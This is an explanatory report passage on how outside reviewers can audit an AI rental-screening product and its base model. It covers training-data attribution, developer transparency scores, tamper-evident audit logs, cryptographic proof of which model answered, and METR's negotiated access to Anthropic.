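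The screening product presents a more basic problem because its "yes" or "no" contains no phrase to trace. If the product's base model were an OLMo model, the inspector could instead search the training data for passages about dismissed eviction cases and read how they describe the tenants. If most of the passages described any filing as a sign of a bad tenant, they would be a plausible but unproven source of the base model's behavior.

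The direct way to test for a cause is to remove the documents, train the model again and see whether its behavior changes. Few organizations could afford to do this with 4.6 trillion tokens. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If a developer had left out one of n training documents, the model's error on a test case would change by roughly:

change in error ≈ (1/n) g_test · H⁻¹ g_doc

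Here g_test and g_doc are the gradients for the test case and the document. H describes how the gradient of the average training error over the n documents changes as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 9 billion weights it has 8.1 × 10^19 entries. Researchers can approximate H, but they still need gradients for a vast number of documents. Liu and colleagues judged the method intractable for training data of this size.

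The vendor's data are small enough for the direct test. Suppose 2,000 of its 50,000 tenancy records mention a dismissed eviction case. The vendor can train one copy of the model without those records and another without 2,000 records chosen at random from the rest. If the penalty for dismissed cases disappears only in the first copy, and does so again when the vendor repeats the training, those records caused the penalty. An outsider cannot run this experiment without the vendor's private records.

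### What open-weight developers disclose

OLMo is unusually open. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their main models, including data sources, computing power and use. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

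Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The other nine companies, also scored in 2024, averaged about 49 in the new index. But some companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

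According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five open-weight developers scored higher than the eight closed ones overall and in every broad area. The published scores work out to averages of 50 for the open group and about 35 for the closed one. But two companies account for the difference:

| Open-weight developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
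| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, below the average for closed developers. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the models that recur in the products and experiments described so far, so an inspector is more likely to deal with a secretive open-weight developer than a transparent one. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data, and it also let outside parties such as auditors see it.

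The scores are now a year old and cover only each company's main model. Google counts as a closed developer in the index, so its score is a poor guide to what it discloses about Gemma. The Allen Institute was not among the 13 companies scored.

### Reconstructing one decision

To explain why an applicant lost an apartment on a particular day, a reviewer needs to know which version of the product was running and what input it received. Even complete training data would not show this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposes that companies keep an audit trail, a dated log that links technical events to the people who approved them and makes later changes detectable.

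Ojewale and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a tool that drafts doctors' visit notes. A hospital's safety office notices that follow-up on abnormal test results was often late when doctors had used the tool. To investigate, the office needs to know which version was active, what instructions it had, how often doctors accepted its drafts nearly unchanged, and who approved its wider use. Ojewale and colleagues point out that this information is usually scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

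The rejected rental applicant from the first example had a dismissed eviction case and a stranger's debt in the search results, and scored 69 against a cutoff of 70. Adapting the proposal to that application gives this list:

| Record | Contents for this application | Who would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and version of the base model; a checksum (a short code computed from the file) for the fine-tuned weights | Vendor |
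| Instructions and settings | The exact wording that asked for "yes" or "no"; software version and numerical precision | Vendor |
| Application | The form as the landlord submitted it | Vendor and landlord |
| Retrieved documents | The search terms and both court records, as they stood that day | Vendor |
| Output | Logits of 2.0 and 1.2, and the score of 69 | Vendor |
| Decision rule | The cutoff of 70, when it took effect and who approved it | Vendor |
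| Human decision | Whether the landlord opened the court records, followed or overrode the label, and gave a reason | Landlord |

The reviewer first reruns the saved inputs through the saved version to confirm that the score is 69. Without the stranger's debt, as in the first example, the score rises to 75. Suppose the reviewer then restores the debt, removes the dismissed eviction case instead, and gets a score of 73. Correcting either problem alone would have kept the applicant above the cutoff, so the "high risk" label depended on both court records. The reviewer can then run the same inputs through the original weights to see whether the base model also penalizes the dismissed case.

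A reviewer may also find causes outside the model in the log. If the vendor had raised the cutoff from 65 to 70 a week earlier, the same application would have passed without a label before then. A reviewer who tested only the current product would not learn this. The landlord's entry is less informative on its own, but thousands of such entries could show whether landlords overlook the label more often for some groups than for others.

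#### Can a reviewer trust the log?

Ojewale and colleagues protect the log with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data behind it, and the software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry t = SHA-256(entry t, hash of entry t − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If the vendor later changed the date of the new cutoff in entry 500, that entry's SHA-256 hash would no longer match the one stored with entry 501.

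A vendor that controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 500 onward, so someone else has to hold a copy of a later hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping services or a ledger run by a neutral party. Neither would reveal an event the vendor never recorded.

Privacy also makes decisions harder to replay. The software that accompanies the proposal logs hashes of requests and replies instead of their full text. A hash can confirm that a saved application is the original, but nobody can recover the application from it. The vendor therefore has to keep the full inputs in a separate, secure store for as long as an applicant might bring a complaint.

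Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes, and that it does not settle who controls access to the logs. They built a small working version but did not test whether it helps investigators. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, so evidence from actual use may follow.

### Inspecting a closed base model

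If the base model is closed, what an inspector can do depends on what its developer offers. The table compares five forms of access.

| Form of access | Inspection steps it permits | Who controls the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Sensitive paired tests; checks for unannounced changes; comparing the base model's scores with the product's | The developer decides which probabilities to report | Ordinary usage fees |
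| Fine-tuning service | Measuring how a vendor's training data change the base model's answers | The developer sets the training method and can refuse data | Fees for training and use |
| Supervised access at the developer's premises | Potentially every step, including internal tests and searches of the training data | The developer, through the terms of access | Months of specialists' time |
| Tests the developer runs | Any test the developer agrees to run | The developer runs the test and reports the result | Mostly the developer's staff time |
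| Cryptographic proof | Confirming which model produced an output | The developer decides what to prove; anyone with the proof can check it | About 72 to 94 times the usual GPU capacity |

Access to a closed model's output probabilities is the closest substitute for running an open model, because an inspector can use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to calculate the base model's score for each application. Services that report probabilities usually do so for only the few most likely tokens. That is enough for a paired test but not for a method like Diff Mining, which compares two models across their whole vocabulary.

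An inspector who has the vendor's tenancy records can use a fine-tuning service to train a copy of the closed model and compare its answers with the original's. Training on invented records would show how easily fine-tuning creates a penalty for dismissed cases, but not whether the vendor's own training did. The new weights stay on the developer's servers, so the inspector cannot steer the model or compare activations.

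#### Relying on the developer's tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

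This arrangement is quick and covers far more tests than METR could have run in ten days, but readers have to trust the developer's figures. An inspector who asks a developer to run 1,000 pairs of rental applications could reduce the need for trust by choosing the cases, keeping them secret until the test begins, and then rerunning a random sample through an ordinary account.

#### Proving which model answered

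Cryptographic proof addresses the narrower problem of whether customers are using the model the auditor tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that evaluation results may no longer be valid if the developer has since modified the model. Statistical checks on hosted models can detect some substitutions, but they need published weights for comparison.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a file that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each reply, it then produces a proof that the committed model generated it. A customer or auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

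In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. One data-center chip then handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best methods of this kind as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

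FlashProve still takes too much computation to prove every reply a busy service sends, but it is practical for an audit. At the reported rates, one chip would take about five hours to prove the answers to 1,000 pairs of applications, each 1,024 tokens long. The proofs would fill 38 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take a little over nine hours. The provider could also prove a random sample of later answers, so that it would risk detection if it switched to a different model.

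The proof covers only the model's computation. The search tool could still return a stranger's debt, and the committed model could still be biased. A commitment to secret weights also does not reveal whose model they came from. Pogorelec also reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the protocol it verified with the proof-checking language Lean, and the code that runs match exactly.

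### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest access to a closed developer in 2026 was the access METR negotiated with Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) compares this arrangement to an employee's access.

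According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work on the estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

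METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see only part of the basis for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

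The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell that the report is incomplete, but other researchers still cannot check its conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes an independent reading more valuable.

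Such heavy redaction can be avoided. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

#### Is negotiated access better than open weights?

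Access to a developer can reveal some things that a file of weights cannot, such as Anthropic's staffing and internal use of AI. METR also saw a private version of the company's August risk report, and was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor with similar access to the developer of the screening product's base model might be able to read the training documents about evictions and the results of the developer's own bias tests, neither of which a downloaded model contains in readable form.

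The objection is that all of this depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic agreed to admit METR and decided what METR could publish. A tenants' group or a defense lawyer has no such access, and an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to avoid antagonizing the developer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anyone with a suitable computer, including researchers the developer would never have admitted, can repeat a test on published weights.

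For a discrimination audit, the objection is the more serious consideration, because a finding that rests on secret evidence may be of little use to rejected applicants and their lawyers, who need evidence that others can examine. However, an auditor could get better terms than METR's, because competitors would learn much less from invented rental applications and their scores than from research plans. The auditor could insist on the right to publish the applications and scores in full and accept redactions elsewhere.

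Even if the developer consents, the auditor needs the screening vendor's permission or a court order to see the vendor's additions and logs. A developer can both publish weights and admit auditors, as IBM does when it publishes weights and lets outside auditors see its training data.
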